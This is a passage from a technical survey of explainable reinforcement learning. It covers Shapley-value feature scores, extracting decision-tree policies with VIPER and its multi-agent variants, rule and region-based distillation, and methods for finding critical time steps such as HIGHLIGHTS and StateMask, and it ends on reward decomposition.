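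Cell 2 of the five-cell grid is a mild case. There, x alone determines that the agent goes north and y alone determines nothing, so y is irrelevant by this definition, yet its behaviour score is −0.10. By the standard of the two papers, this score is an error. Beechey and colleagues consider it informative, because partial knowledge would make the agent more likely to go the wrong way. The disagreement is about whether an explanation should cover only what suffices for the decision or also what would have happened with less information.

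### Larger problems

Exact SVERL scores take as much computation as any exact Shapley values, and each coalition's value also depends on an average over the states that the agent visits. The largest example in Beechey and colleagues is a game of Minesweeper on a 4-by-4 board, with about 175,000 states, 16 features and therefore 65,536 coalitions, which they describe as the feasible limit. The example shows that the method can identify an important feature in a problem that is hard to work out by eye. In two successive positions, one opened square has by far the highest outcome score, and it is the only square whose number reveals where the second mine is.

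For anything bigger, the paper proposes sampling: draw a random order of features, draw states consistent with the known features, and average the differences. The difficulty is that this first requires learning which states go with which partial observations, a step the paper outlines but doesn't test.

Summarising scores over many states isn't simple either. Beechey and colleagues prove that when states are weighted by how often the agent visits them, a feature's behaviour scores always average to zero, and so do its prediction scores. Outcome scores don't cancel in this way. The 2023 paper also has a global version that hides a feature in every state at once. In the five-cell grid, this version gives x a score of 1.43 and y a score of 0.64.

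Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) apply Shapley scores to Atari in *ReShap* by reducing the number of features. Their network compresses four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels, 28,224 numbers in all, into 16 features. They record 1,000 episodes per game, calculate SHAP scores for the 16 features in the states the agent visits, and fit a simple copy of the policy, such as a decision tree, to the recorded states and actions. They report that the copies remain competitive with the original agents and that trees generally do best.

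This makes the calculation practical, but the 16 features are outputs of a neural network and have no names. A high score for one of them doesn't show what on the screen that feature responds to, which saliency maps were meant to show. Qian and colleagues also list averaging actions as one of two ways to value a coalition. Beechey and colleagues had rejected this method for discrete actions, and Qian and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man agents choose among nine of them. Qian and colleagues don't use the SHAP scores to select the training data or fit the copies, so the copies' success in the games is no evidence that the scores are right.

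## Explaining the whole policy: decision trees extracted from neural networks

The simple copies that Qian and colleagues fitted to their Atari agents included decision trees. A small enough tree can explain the whole policy because a person can read it from top to bottom. It consists of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one feature of the state with a threshold, and every path through the tests ends in an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a widely used method for extracting such trees from neural networks. The paper's main aim was verification, which means proving mathematically that a policy has a certain property. This is very hard for neural networks and much easier for trees.

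### Why plain imitation fails

The obvious approach is to run the network (the expert) for many episodes, record its action in each state, and train a tree to predict those actions. This can fail when the tree controls the agent. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that a learner that makes one mistake may reach situations the expert never encountered. It has no training examples for them, so it is likely to make more mistakes.

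The same paper introduced DAGGER, an algorithm in which the current tree chooses the agent's actions and the expert labels each state the agent visits with the action the expert would have taken. The algorithm then trains a new tree on all the states labelled so far. After several rounds, the data include the states that the tree's mistakes lead to, along with the expert's actions for recovering from them.

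DAGGER still treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) gives the example of learning to drive near the edge of a cliff, where some errors matter more than others.

Bastani and colleagues construct a case in which choosing the copy with fewer errors means choosing the worse one. In a version with numbers filled in, an agent has 30 time steps and starts in the middle of a row of cells. A turning eight cells to the left leads to a reward of 30, and a reward of 29.5 lies nine cells to the right. The expert walks left and takes the turning. A copy that always goes left agrees with the expert in nine of its ten steps but misses the turning and earns nothing, while a copy that always goes right earns 29.5 despite disagreeing with the expert almost everywhere.

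### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

VIPER avoids this by using the expert's Q-values as well as its actions. The loss from taking action a in state s is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), the return the agent gives up if it takes a once and the expert then takes over. Bastani and colleagues prove that the losses from all the copy's steps add up, on average, to exactly the difference between the expert's total reward and the copy's. The copy that goes left makes one mistake and loses 30. The other copy loses nothing on its early steps, because the expert could still turn round and reach the 30 in time. Its only loss is 0.5, on the step into the ninth cell.

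Standard algorithms for growing trees don't minimise this cost. VIPER therefore gives each state a weight in advance, equal to the cost of the worst action there:

$$\tilde\ell(s) = V^{*}(s) - \min_{a} Q^{*}(s,a)$$

In each round, it draws a training set from the collected states with probabilities proportional to these weights, so states where a mistake could do a lot of harm appear more often. It then grows a new tree. At the end, it keeps the tree that performs best in test runs.

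The weight only roughly approximates the loss it stands in for. In the row of cells, stepping down anywhere except at the turning ends the episode with no reward. The worst action therefore reduces the return by 30 in every cell on the way, so the turning gets no extra weight. Bastani and colleagues' theoretical guarantees also don't apply to trees, for which they describe their procedure as a heuristic.

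### Small trees and large ones

In Atari Pong, the expert played from screen images and always scored the maximum of 21. The trees received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead. The table gives the number of nodes (tests and actions) in the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Score in Pong | VIPER | DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

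For cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, a tree with one test and two possible actions achieved a perfect score. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree scored 4,014 and the network 4,189, but the tree had 9,757 nodes. A computer can check a tree that large, but a person could not understand it as a whole.

Later work qualifies these results. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) notes that the cart-pole task was an easier version, with 200 steps instead of 500 and less randomness. On the harder version, VIPER trees with up to eight levels of tests scored 480 and DAGGER-style trees scored 476. The paper also cites Kohler and colleagues (2024), who found that VIPER's sampling performed no better than DAGGER for interpretable trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023)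 accepts that VIPER produces much smaller trees than DAGGER, but argues that better trade-offs between size and performance exist. The advantage in Pong is large, but it comes from one game.

### What Bastani and colleagues proved

The most complete proof concerns a toy version of Pong where a wall replaces the opponent, so the player loses only by missing the ball. VIPER's tree for this game had 31 nodes and scored perfectly in 50 test runs. Bastani and colleagues wrote the game's physics and the tree as linear inequalities. They then checked that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always comes back up within 40 steps, using Z3, a program that either finds a solution to such inequalities or proves that there is none.

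Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues located the states in which the tree performed badly and added one test at the top of the tree to handle them. Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also solved the problem. Every check took less than five seconds.

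The results for cart-pole rest on more approximations. Z3 proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps under a linear approximation of the physics. Stability is a stricter property, which requires the system to settle at its goal. Neither the tree nor the network was stable, since a perfect score only requires the pole not to fall. Bastani and colleagues then extracted another tree from a conventional controller and verified that it was stable in a small region around the upright position.

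For Atari Pong they had no model of the physics, so they checked only robustness, meaning how far a state can shift before the tree's action changes. The check took under three seconds for each of five states. Reluplex, a verification program for neural networks, took 12 to 649 seconds for four of those states with a comparable network, and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

### Trees for a team

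Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended VIPER to several agents in *MAVIPER*. Their simpler algorithm, IVIPER, extracts a tree for each agent separately. While it trains one agent's tree, the expert networks control all the other agents. This works well if only one agent will use a tree. If they all do, each tree has to work with teammates that behave differently from the experts it trained with, because a small tree can't imitate its expert in every situation.

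MAVIPER trains the trees together. The trees control the whole team during data collection, and the algorithm adds one level to each tree in turn. Before choosing a test for one agent's tree, it uses temporary trees to fill in the missing levels and predicts what every agent's finished tree would do in each recorded state. It then chooses the test without the states where more than one agent would choose a different action from its expert. The reasoning is that one agent's correct action achieves little when its teammates act wrongly, so a small tree should use its few tests on states where the team can succeed.

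MAVIPER also changes the weights. With x for the observations of all agents and $a_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone except agent i, the weight is

$$\tilde\ell_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\Big[Q_i^{*}\big(x,\pi_i^{*}(x),a_{-i}\big) - \min_{a_i} Q_i^{*}\big(x,a_i,a_{-i}\big)\Big]$$

This is how much agent i would lose by taking its worst action, averaged over the actions its teammates might take. IVIPER calculates the same difference only for the case in which all the teammates act like experts.

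MAVIPER and IVIPER differed most clearly in a task called physical deception, in which two defenders try to cover two targets while an adversary tries to reach the real one without knowing which it is. Using trees with four levels of tests, MAVIPER's defenders succeeded in 77% of episodes on average across five kinds of adversary, compared with 33% for IVIPER's and 89% for the original networks. Milani and colleagues found that each MAVIPER defender mostly used the position of a different target, whereas both IVIPER defenders concentrated on the real one. That left the other target uncovered and made it easier for the adversary to guess which was real.

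MAVIPER's advantage was smaller elsewhere. When two predators chased two prey, it significantly outperformed IVIPER in only two of the comparisons. Even in physical deception, the two methods did about equally well at six levels when Milani and colleagues measured reward instead of success, because a defender's reward depends partly on how badly the adversary plays.

In *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025) found a further weakness in MAVIPER when they tested it on traffic lights on simulated roads in Cologne and Ingolstadt. Its trees produced the longest average queues of all the methods in the main comparison, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped with IVIPER's. Their algorithm, HydraVIPER, grows the trees separately but trains them on the same states, chosen by how much the team as a whole could lose there. In Ingolstadt, the average queue was 19.8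 with HydraVIPER, 24.3 with MAVIPER and 23.0 with the original networks. In a navigation task with three agents, HydraVIPER matched MAVIPER's performance in about 3.5 minutes of computing instead of nearly six hours. Coordination therefore doesn't require growing the trees jointly, as long as they learn from the same critical states.

### Readable trees and individual contributions

The two MAVIPER trees show which target each defender watches, but not how much each defender contributes, which depends on the task, as it did with the couriers. Success requires covering both targets at once, so a lone defender would almost always fail. Each defender's leave-one-out score is therefore about 77 percentage points, and its Shapley value is about half that.

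Milani and colleagues report one number for individual agents. They replace one agent's network with its tree, leave the other networks in place, and divide the team's new performance by its original performance. This resembles leave-one-out, with the tree standing in for the removed agent, but it measures how well the tree copies the agent, so an exact copy scores 1 whether the agent is indispensable or useless.

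### Run the tree or keep the network?

VIPER is usually classed as a post-hoc method because it extracts the tree from a network that has already been trained. Milani and colleagues point out, however, that they use it to produce interpretable policies for deployment. Whether the label fits depends on whether the tree or the network is then used to choose actions. If the tree is used, it describes the policy exactly, but if the network stays in use and the tree only explains it, every disagreement between them is an error in the explanation.

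In the toy Pong game, for example, the tree's paddle failed at the edge of the screen, a case the original network handled correctly. A developer who relied on the tree to understand the network would have looked for a fault the network didn't have. This is the best argument for running the tree itself instead of the network. The tree then no longer has to match the network, and anyone who finds a fault can repair it by adding a test to the tree. The Ingolstadt result shows that running the tree needn't reduce performance.

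The argument for keeping the network is that trees often perform worse or become too large to read. In the three-agent navigation task, none of the tree methods matched the networks. *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, a 2021 paper on learning tree policies, observes that extracted trees perform poorly whenever a tree approximates the expert badly. Growing the tree directly by reinforcement learning avoids copying, but Chen, Milani and their co-authors report that such methods train unstably and perform worse.

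Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the network and explain only the limits on what it may do. A shield computed from a model of the environment blocks actions that are too risky, and small trees explain the shield's decisions. In their example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle at position 7. One tree shows that the situation is critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres, and another shows that only braking is safe because it is less than 5 metres. The network can remain as complex as the task requires, but the approach needs a model of the risks and doesn't explain why the agent prefers one permitted action to another.

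If a tree with a few dozen nodes performs nearly as well as the network, there is little reason to keep the network. The evidence that such small trees can do this comes mostly from tasks with a handful of meaningful features. The tree for the running robot had 9,757 nodes, which suggests that small trees cannot always match the network on harder control tasks.

### Rules and regions

Recent research also uses readable forms other than decision trees. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) search for the shortest set of logical rules that accounts for an agent's recorded actions. A person first has to define the terms used in the rules, such as "good shelf" for a shelf that is due for delivery. For two warehouse robots, one learned rule is that a robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a good shelf is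 at most one cell to the north.

These rules are easy to read but cover little of the agent's behaviour. Veronese and colleagues define an activation rate, the share of the agent's actions that the rules would also have produced in the same states. In the warehouse it rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, so the final rules missed more than two thirds of the actions. The measure also doesn't penalise rules for suggesting an action when the agent does something else, so a rule that always suggested moving forward would score 100% for that action.

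Short rules can also be misread. Veronese and colleagues interpret one to mean that the robot loads when a good shelf is one cell ahead, but the printed rule requires a distance of zero, which suggests that the robot is already under the shelf.

*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) divides the state space into regions, each with its own linear formula for the action. Each region contains the states that are closer to its central point than to any other region's. The algorithm starts with one region and adds more where the network's critic gives the formula's actions a low value.

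In one run on Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, three regions were enough. With position x and velocity v, the formula for the middle region is

$$F = -1.846x + 39.945v - 1.567$$

At x = −0.6, a stationary car gets a force of −0.46, which pushes it to the left. If it is moving right at 0.03, the force is +0.74. The formula thus pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, which builds up momentum. Harder tasks need more regions, as these averages over 20 runs show:

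| Task | Network's return | Return of the regional formulas | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 |
| Lunar Lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 |
| Bipedal Walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 |

Placing the regions at random gave similar or slightly better returns in the first two tasks but needed more than twice as many regions, so the critic helps keep the explanation small. However, it ranks states by the value of the formula's action, not by how much worse that action is than the network's. A state with a low expected return can therefore be given new regions even if the formula acts well there. The formulas also learn only from states that the network visited, a limitation that DAGGER was designed to address, and this may contribute to the large loss on Bipedal Walker. Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between regions may be too complex to give any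 insight.

### Explaining one behaviour

*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the whole policy is often the wrong thing to explain. Its example is a warehouse robot that stacks boxes well but drives at others and swerves at the last moment. An explanation of the robot's whole policy would mostly describe how it stacks boxes. But explaining a single action can be too narrow. If a music service plays the same song for 10% of all requests, each choice may seem normal on its own.

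They propose to explain a behaviour, which they define as a pattern of actions that recurs across episodes, can be stronger or weaker, and concerns only certain situations or kinds of action. Formally, a behaviour measure is a function m that assigns a number to each policy π, and a higher number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For tailgating, they suggest

$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D_{\text{close}}}\big[1 - \pi(\text{slower} \mid o)\big]$$

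The quantity m(π) is the average probability that the agent does not slow down, taken over a fixed set of observations in which the car ahead is close. Asking why the agent tailgates then means asking why m(π) is high.

Rachum and colleagues describe how to adapt three existing methods to answer this question, but they don't implement the adaptations. Beechey and colleagues' Shapley scores could divide m(π), rather than the return, among the features of the state. Another method could identify the training experiences that raised m(π), and a third could find the smallest change to the policy that would lower m(π).

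The observations are difficult to choose. One policy may overtake when the next car is 20 metres ahead and another at 10 metres, so a measure that uses only observations at 20 metres would miss the second policy's overtaking. A fixed set of observations could also include situations that a policy never reaches, where it may act strangely.

Rachum and colleagues recommend measures that depend only on how likely the agent is to take certain actions, and they deliberately leave out the consequences. These measures take little compute because they don't require running the environment. In a team of warehouse robots, such a measure could show how strongly each robot tends to swerve late, but not how much that habit contributed to a collision, which also depends on what the other robots did.

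## Explaining by moments: finding the time steps that decide an episode

An episode that ends in a robot collision may contain thousands of time steps, and at most of them the robot could have done almost anything without changing the result. Step-level methods look for the few steps where its action mattered. A developer can then study those steps, or retrain the agent from them, without having to understand the whole policy.

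### Ranking states by what is at stake

The simplest approach uses the agent's Q-values. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state as the gap between its best and its worst action:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

If the agent always takes the best action, this is the same kind of weight that VIPER gives a state. In the corridor, the gap is 0.81 in cell 1 (where stepping left leaves the robot in place), 1.71 in cell 2 and 1.9 in cell 3, so the step just before the reward ranks highest.

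The algorithm uses the ranking to make a short video summary of the agent's behavior. From 50 simulated games, it keeps five clips of 40 consecutive states, each including about ten states after the important one. When a new state is more important than the least important one in the summary, its clip replaces that state's clip. Because all five clips could show similar situations, a variant compares each new state with the most similar one already included and can replace only that one. In Ms. Pac-Man, the important states include close encounters with ghosts and chances to eat them, and people who watched these clips were better at picking the stronger of two agents than people who watched random clips.

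The gap is misleading when the agent would never take the worst action. Suppose a third action in cell 1 would send the robot down an open stairwell and end the run with no reward. The gap in cell 1 rises from 0.81 to 8.1, making it the most important cell in the corridor by this measure, although the robot still rolls past as before. Comparing the best action with the average of all three lowers the score to 2.97, but it is still the highest in the corridor. Amir and Amir acknowledge this problem for tasks with many possible actions.

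They also point out that the Q-values are the agent's own estimates. If the agent is badly trained, its estimates may not reflect the danger of a state, so the summary can leave out the situation a viewer most needs to see. *I Don't Think So* (2021) describes a further difficulty in comparing agents. Two agents may act alike wherever the gap is large, and so have similar summaries, but still differ greatly in overall ability.

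### Learning which actions can be random

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) does not use Q-values and needs only black-box access to the agent. It relies on the fact that random actions affect the outcome more at some moments than at others. In Pong, for example, a player who has just returned the ball can move at random for a while without affecting the score, but random moves as the ball arrives will probably lose the point.

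A second network, the mask, receives the state at each time step and outputs $m_t$, which is 0 or 1. The action that the agent actually performs is

$$a_t^{\text{performed}} = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{if } m_t = 0 \\ a_{\text{random}} & \text{if } m_t = 1 \end{cases}$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's own choice and $a_{\text{random}}$ is a different action drawn at random. The importance of a step is the probability that the mask leaves the agent's choice alone.

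Write η(π) for the expected return of the original agent and η(π_θ) for its expected return with a mask whose parameters are θ. The mask should randomise as many actions as it can while keeping the two equal:

$$\min_\theta \big|\eta(\pi_\theta) - \eta(\pi)\big| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[m_t] \ge c$$

The constraint sets a minimum share of steps to mask. Without it, a mask that never intervened would be a perfect solution but would not explain which steps matter.

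Training the mask is itself a reinforcement learning problem. Cheng and colleagues freeze the agent, treat it as part of the environment, and estimate η(π) from 500 episodes. They then repeatedly run the masked agent, estimate how each decision to mask affected the return, and adjust the mask. If the masked agent earns less than the original, the update should raise its return, and if it earns more, the update should lower it. Simply switching between the two could make the return swing back and forth around the target, so they want each new return to satisfy

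$$\eta(\pi_{\text{old}}) \le \eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le 2\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi_{\text{old}})$$

If the original agent earns 10 and the masked one earns 7, any new value from 7 to 13 is at least as close to 10. A multiplier λ enforces the upper limit. It grows when the estimated return is too high, and once it passes 1, the update pushes the return down instead of up. PPO, a standard training algorithm, keeps each change to the mask small, and a bonus with weight w replaces the hard constraint and encourages masking.

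The theoretical guarantee of steady improvement covers only masked agents that earn less than the original. If the masked agent earned 12, the permitted range would have a lower limit of 12 and an upper limit of 8, which is impossible. In practice, the difference shrank steadily in all ten tasks that Cheng and colleagues tried. More puzzlingly, they set w to zero in five of those tasks, which removed the reward for masking from the training formula. When they varied w in two games, the quality of the explanations changed little.

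The tasks include balancing a pole, board games, simulated humanoids, the strategy game StarCraft II and DouDizhu, a card game in which one player opposes two others. In games with several players, these methods explain one player at a time and hold the others' policies fixed. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends the idea to masks for several agents.

Some of the results are predictable. In a penalty shoot-out, the kicker's important steps are those around contact with the ball, because nothing it does while the ball is in flight can affect the goal. The StarCraft II result is less predictable. The mask marked the early steps as critical, when the agent builds up its economy and army. It marked the last steps of the final assault as unimportant, because by then the opponent's army was gone and the agent's units would have attacked automatically.

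### How well the mask finds critical steps

Over 500 episodes per task, masking changed the average return by 0% to 15%, with a mean of 5.2%. This confirms that the training worked, but it isn't strong evidence for the explanations, because a mask that changed no actions would leave the return unchanged.

The fidelity test is more demanding. Cheng and colleagues took it from EDGE, the earlier method that fits a statistical model to recorded episodes and predicts their final reward. They select the top 10% to 40% of steps in an episode and find the longest unbroken block among them. They replay the episode up to that block, force the agent to act at random throughout it, and then let the agent finish. If the reward changes by d out of a possible $d_{\max}$, and the block takes up l of the episode's L steps, the score is

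$$\log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}} - \log\frac{l}{L}$$

For a block of ten steps in an episode of 100, the score is 2.3 if the reward changes by the maximum and 0 if it changes by a tenth of that. StateMask had the highest scores in all ten tasks. Cheng and colleagues present these scores as bar charts, but they give exact figures for a related test, in which they attacked the agent at the 10% of steps that each method ranked highest. The table shows the resulting fall in the agent's win rate, in percentage points. LazyMDP ranks steps by the difference between the best and the average Q-value, and Value-max ranks them by the state value alone.

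| Game | StateMask | EDGE | LazyMDP | Value-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 84.9 | 63.0 | 36.2 | 0.4 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 35.9 | 2.6 | 28.9 | 14.8 |
| Connect 4 | 35.4 | 33.3 | 22.6 | 26.3 |
| Breakthrough | 88.7 | 6.5 | 18.9 | 18.0 |
| DouDizhu | 29.9 | 0.3 | 25.2 | 18.6 |
| StarCraft II | 83.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 77.3 |

The lead is very large in Breakthrough, a board game, but within the margin of error in Connect 4. It also depends on attacking only a few steps. When 30% of steps are attacked, the StarCraft II agent loses 97 points under all four methods.

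The fidelity test somewhat favours StateMask, because it randomises actions, as StateMask's own training did. It also examines only one block of time steps, so it doesn't penalise a method for missing a decisive moment elsewhere in the episode. In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that existing tests penalise false alarms but tend to ignore misses.

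StateMask's other advantage is that it trains in the environment itself. Cheng, Yu and Xing note that methods that learn from recorded episodes, such as EDGE, depend on the quality of the recordings and have trouble judging states that never appear in them. But training a mask requires trying random actions, which for a car or a warehouse robot requires a good simulator. Sometimes only recordings are available. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, 2023) describes a method that needs only videos of episodes, with no labels for the actions.

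### Repairing a policy from its critical moments

If a few steps decided an episode, it makes sense to practise those steps. Cheng and colleagues find the most critical block of steps in each recorded episode, reset the game to the start of that block and continue training the agent from there. This raised the win rate by 1.9 points in Pong and 2.4 in Connect 4. Agents taken from halfway through their training had more to learn, and gained 13.6 points in Pong, 37.6 in Connect 4 and 69.0 in Breakthrough.

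It is unclear how much of this is due to the explanations. In Breakthrough, the other three methods led to gains of 65.8 to 68.8 points, almost the same as StateMask's. The comparison also lacks an agent that trained for longer from the normal starting position. A half-trained agent would presumably have improved that way too.

In *RICE*, a follow-up by much the same team, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) partly fill this gap. They observe that agents retrained only from critical states tend to overfit to them, so they start some episodes from a critical state and others from the normal beginning, and add a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. In simulated robot tasks and four applications, including driving and network defence, this worked better than the original repair method. It also worked better than restarting from randomly chosen visited states, which is the most direct evidence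 that identifying the critical states helps.

*RICE* also simplifies the mask by assuming that a random action is never better, on average, than following the policy. Masking then can't raise the expected return, so the absolute value is unnecessary and the mask can maximise the masked agent's return plus a bonus for each masked step.

The assumption is reasonable for a good agent but fails at the steps where a faulty agent goes wrong. The supplement to *StateMask* had already tested almost the same design on half-trained agents. In Breakthrough, the masked agent's return differed from the original's by 28.6% with the simpler mask, compared with 12.9% with the standard one, because the simpler mask replaced bad moves with random ones and the agent won more often. The simpler mask labelled the agent's blunders as unimportant, although a developer would be looking for them. *RICE* reports fidelity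 similar to StateMask's on its own tasks, so the problem may not always be serious, but I expect it to matter most for the agents that most need repair.

### What makes a moment critical

All these methods claim to find critical steps, but they compare the agent's action with different alternatives. Grushin and colleagues propose a standard against which to check them. Their "true criticality" is the return that the agent loses if it acts at random for n steps from time t and then resumes its policy:

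$$c(t,n;\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[G]$$

Here π′(t,n) is the policy with those n random steps. To estimate the difference, they save the state of the simulator at time t and run many random continuations. This is too slow while an agent is operating, so they measure how well scores that are faster to compute, such as the difference between the best and the worst action, predict it. From this they derive a safety margin, the number of random actions that the agent can very probably take before its expected loss exceeds a chosen limit. In the Atari game Beamrider, the 5% of moments with the smallest margins contained 47% of one agent's losses. An operator who watched only those moments might therefore have prevented almost half of those losses.

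Other definitions don't rely on random actions. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) calls a state critical if changing the policy there would bring a large gain. In its example, an agent must fetch a key and open a door. Picking up the key is critical, but so are some steps on the way to it, because the agent's policy is flawed there. *CARL* (2025) studies a language-model agent that searches for answers to questions, and measures how much the reward varies when the agent's action at a state is resampled. Of 294 states, more than half were ones where the choice of action had almost no effect on the outcome, while in about 10% it had a large effect (a standard deviation above 0.4).

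These definitions can differ widely. Suppose that in some state, one action leads to a return of 10 and two others lead to 0. A competent agent always takes the first action, a faulty one always takes the second, and they behave identically after this step.

| Measure | Competent agent | Faulty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst action | 10 | 10 |
| Loss if a different random action replaces the agent's | 10 | −5 |
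| Loss if any random action replaces it | 6.67 | −3.33 |
| Gain from correcting the policy | 0 | 10 |
| Variation when the agent chooses again | 0 | 0 |

HIGHLIGHTS uses the first row and gives both agents the same score. StateMask makes the replacement in the second row, but its objective ignores the sign and so favors leaving both agents' actions in place. The simplified objective in *RICE* rewards masking the faulty agent's action. The third row gives the true criticality of a single step. The last two rows correspond to the language-model papers. By *CARL*'s measure, this step doesn't matter for either agent because neither ever varies its choice.

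Criticality also depends on what the agent can do afterwards. For example, the same wrong action in the same state can be harmless for a network that corrects it within two steps, but fatal for a decision tree that was trained to copy the network by plain imitation and never learned to recover. This is why the number of random steps, n, matters. In Pong, one wrong move while the ball is far away is harmless, but a long series of them may lose the point.

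Steps can also matter only in combination. Suppose robot C passes the door switch twice, and pressing it either time keeps the door open for the rest of the run. Randomising one pass loses the team nothing, but randomising both loses it nearly all of its 10. Neither pass would look critical in a test of single steps, just as leave-one-out gave each courier a score of 0. StateMask does better here because it masks many steps in the same episode, so it has to leave at least one press unmasked. But its objective doesn't determine which one, so it could mark the first press as critical and the second as irrelevant, or the reverse. Either answer would be misleading on its own.

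Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. If a good action gains 3 points and a bad one loses 3, masking both may leave the return unchanged, and both will seem unimportant. This can happen even when the two actions occur in different episodes, because the objective compares averages over many episodes.

### From moments to whole runs

Some questions are about a longer stretch of behaviour, such as why a car took one route rather than another. In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) rank whole runs, or trajectories, by averaging a score over their steps. Their preferred score multiplies the Q-value gap by the state's value relative to the final state's value, which gives more weight to states close to the goal.

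They compared six scores on runs collected throughout training. In LunarLander, where a craft has to land, the five runs with the highest average gap all lasted the maximum of 1,000 steps and earned 117 points on average. The adjusted score selected runs that averaged 319 steps and 207 points. This shows another way the plain gap can mislead: a craft that hovers without landing could crash at any moment, so its gap may stay large while it achieves nothing. The result is weaker evidence for the merits of the adjusted score, because a score that favours high-value states should find successful runs, and sorting the runs by reward would also have found them.

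The second half of the method comes closer to an explanation. At each step of the selected run, Clifford and colleagues forbid the action that the agent took, then let the policy choose another and continue from there. In Acrobot, where an agent swings up a two-link arm, every alternative took longer than the original run. This comparison shows quite directly why the agent acted one way and not another, though a run chosen for its good outcome is likely to beat its alternatives partly through luck. Clifford and colleagues add that the runs of a fully trained agent are often too similar for a ranking to be informative, and they suggest looking for critical states within a single run instead.

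*TREX* looks for recurring behaviours in agents that balance two objectives. For each balance, it records 25 episodes, cuts them into overlapping pieces of 20 steps and groups similar pieces into clusters. It then trains one copy of the agent on all the pieces, and further copies with one cluster left out each time. If a copy trained without a certain cluster is faster but wastes energy, that cluster presumably contained slow, energy-efficient movement.

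This happened with HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, when speed and energy saving had equal weight. Removing cluster 0 raised the speed score by 34% and lowered the energy-saving score by 15%. Removing cluster 2 lowered the speed score by 29% and raised the energy-saving score by 11%. Videos fit these results, since the robot takes short, slow hops in cluster 0 and longer strides in cluster 2. (The paper's discussion section describes the result for cluster 0 the wrong way round.)

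The weakness is that these changes occur in a copy of the agent, not in the agent itself. For a swimming robot with equally weighted objectives, the copy trained on all the data scored 23% lower than the original agent on the first objective. Removing two of the three clusters changed that score by about 26% in either direction, which is barely more than the copying error. The tables don't include the spread over repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell which changes are real. Repeating the training would take a lot of computation, because every cluster needs a new policy.

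Like leave-one-out, removing one cluster at a time can miss a cluster's importance when other clusters can replace it. When HalfCheetah's speed was weighted three times as heavily as energy saving, removing any one of the six clusters changed neither score by more than 5%. The robot was still running fast, so some of its movements must have mattered. The remaining clusters probably contained enough similar strides to teach a copy the same gait, much as courier B can deliver the parcel when A is missing.

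## Whether explanations help people: reward breakdowns and summaries tested on users

Replaying an episode with random actions can test whether an explanation picked out the right steps. To find out whether the explanation helps people understand the agent, researchers have to test it on users. They can ask users whether they like the explanation or check whether it helps them predict what the agent does, and the two measures can give different results.

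### One bar for each kind of reward

Reward decomposition explains why an agent chose one action over another. Many reward functions are sums of parts that people can understand. A delivery robot, for example, might gain points for deliveries and lose points for collisions and battery use. Standard training uses only the sum, so the robot's Q-values show how much it prefers an action but not which parts of the reward account for that preference.

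Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep the parts separate. For each reward type c, the agent learns a value $Q_c(s,a)$, the return it expects from rewards of that type alone. The usual Q-value is the sum of these, and the agent still picks the action with the highest sum:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

To compare two actions, they subtract one set of values from the other, type by type, and draw the differences as bars:

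$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

Suppose the robot can take a shortcut through a busy hall or a detour around it:

| Reward type | Detour | Shortcut | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 6.5 | 8.0 | −1.5 |
| Battery use | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Collisions | −0.5 | −3.5 | +3.0 |
| Disturbing people | −0.2 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Total | 4.8 | 3.4 | +1.4 |

The robot takes the detour mainly because it predicts fewer collisions, and this outweighs the later delivery and extra battery use. Unlike the saliency maps of Greydanus and colleagues, the bars show whether each factor counts for or against the detour, and they measure it in units of reward.

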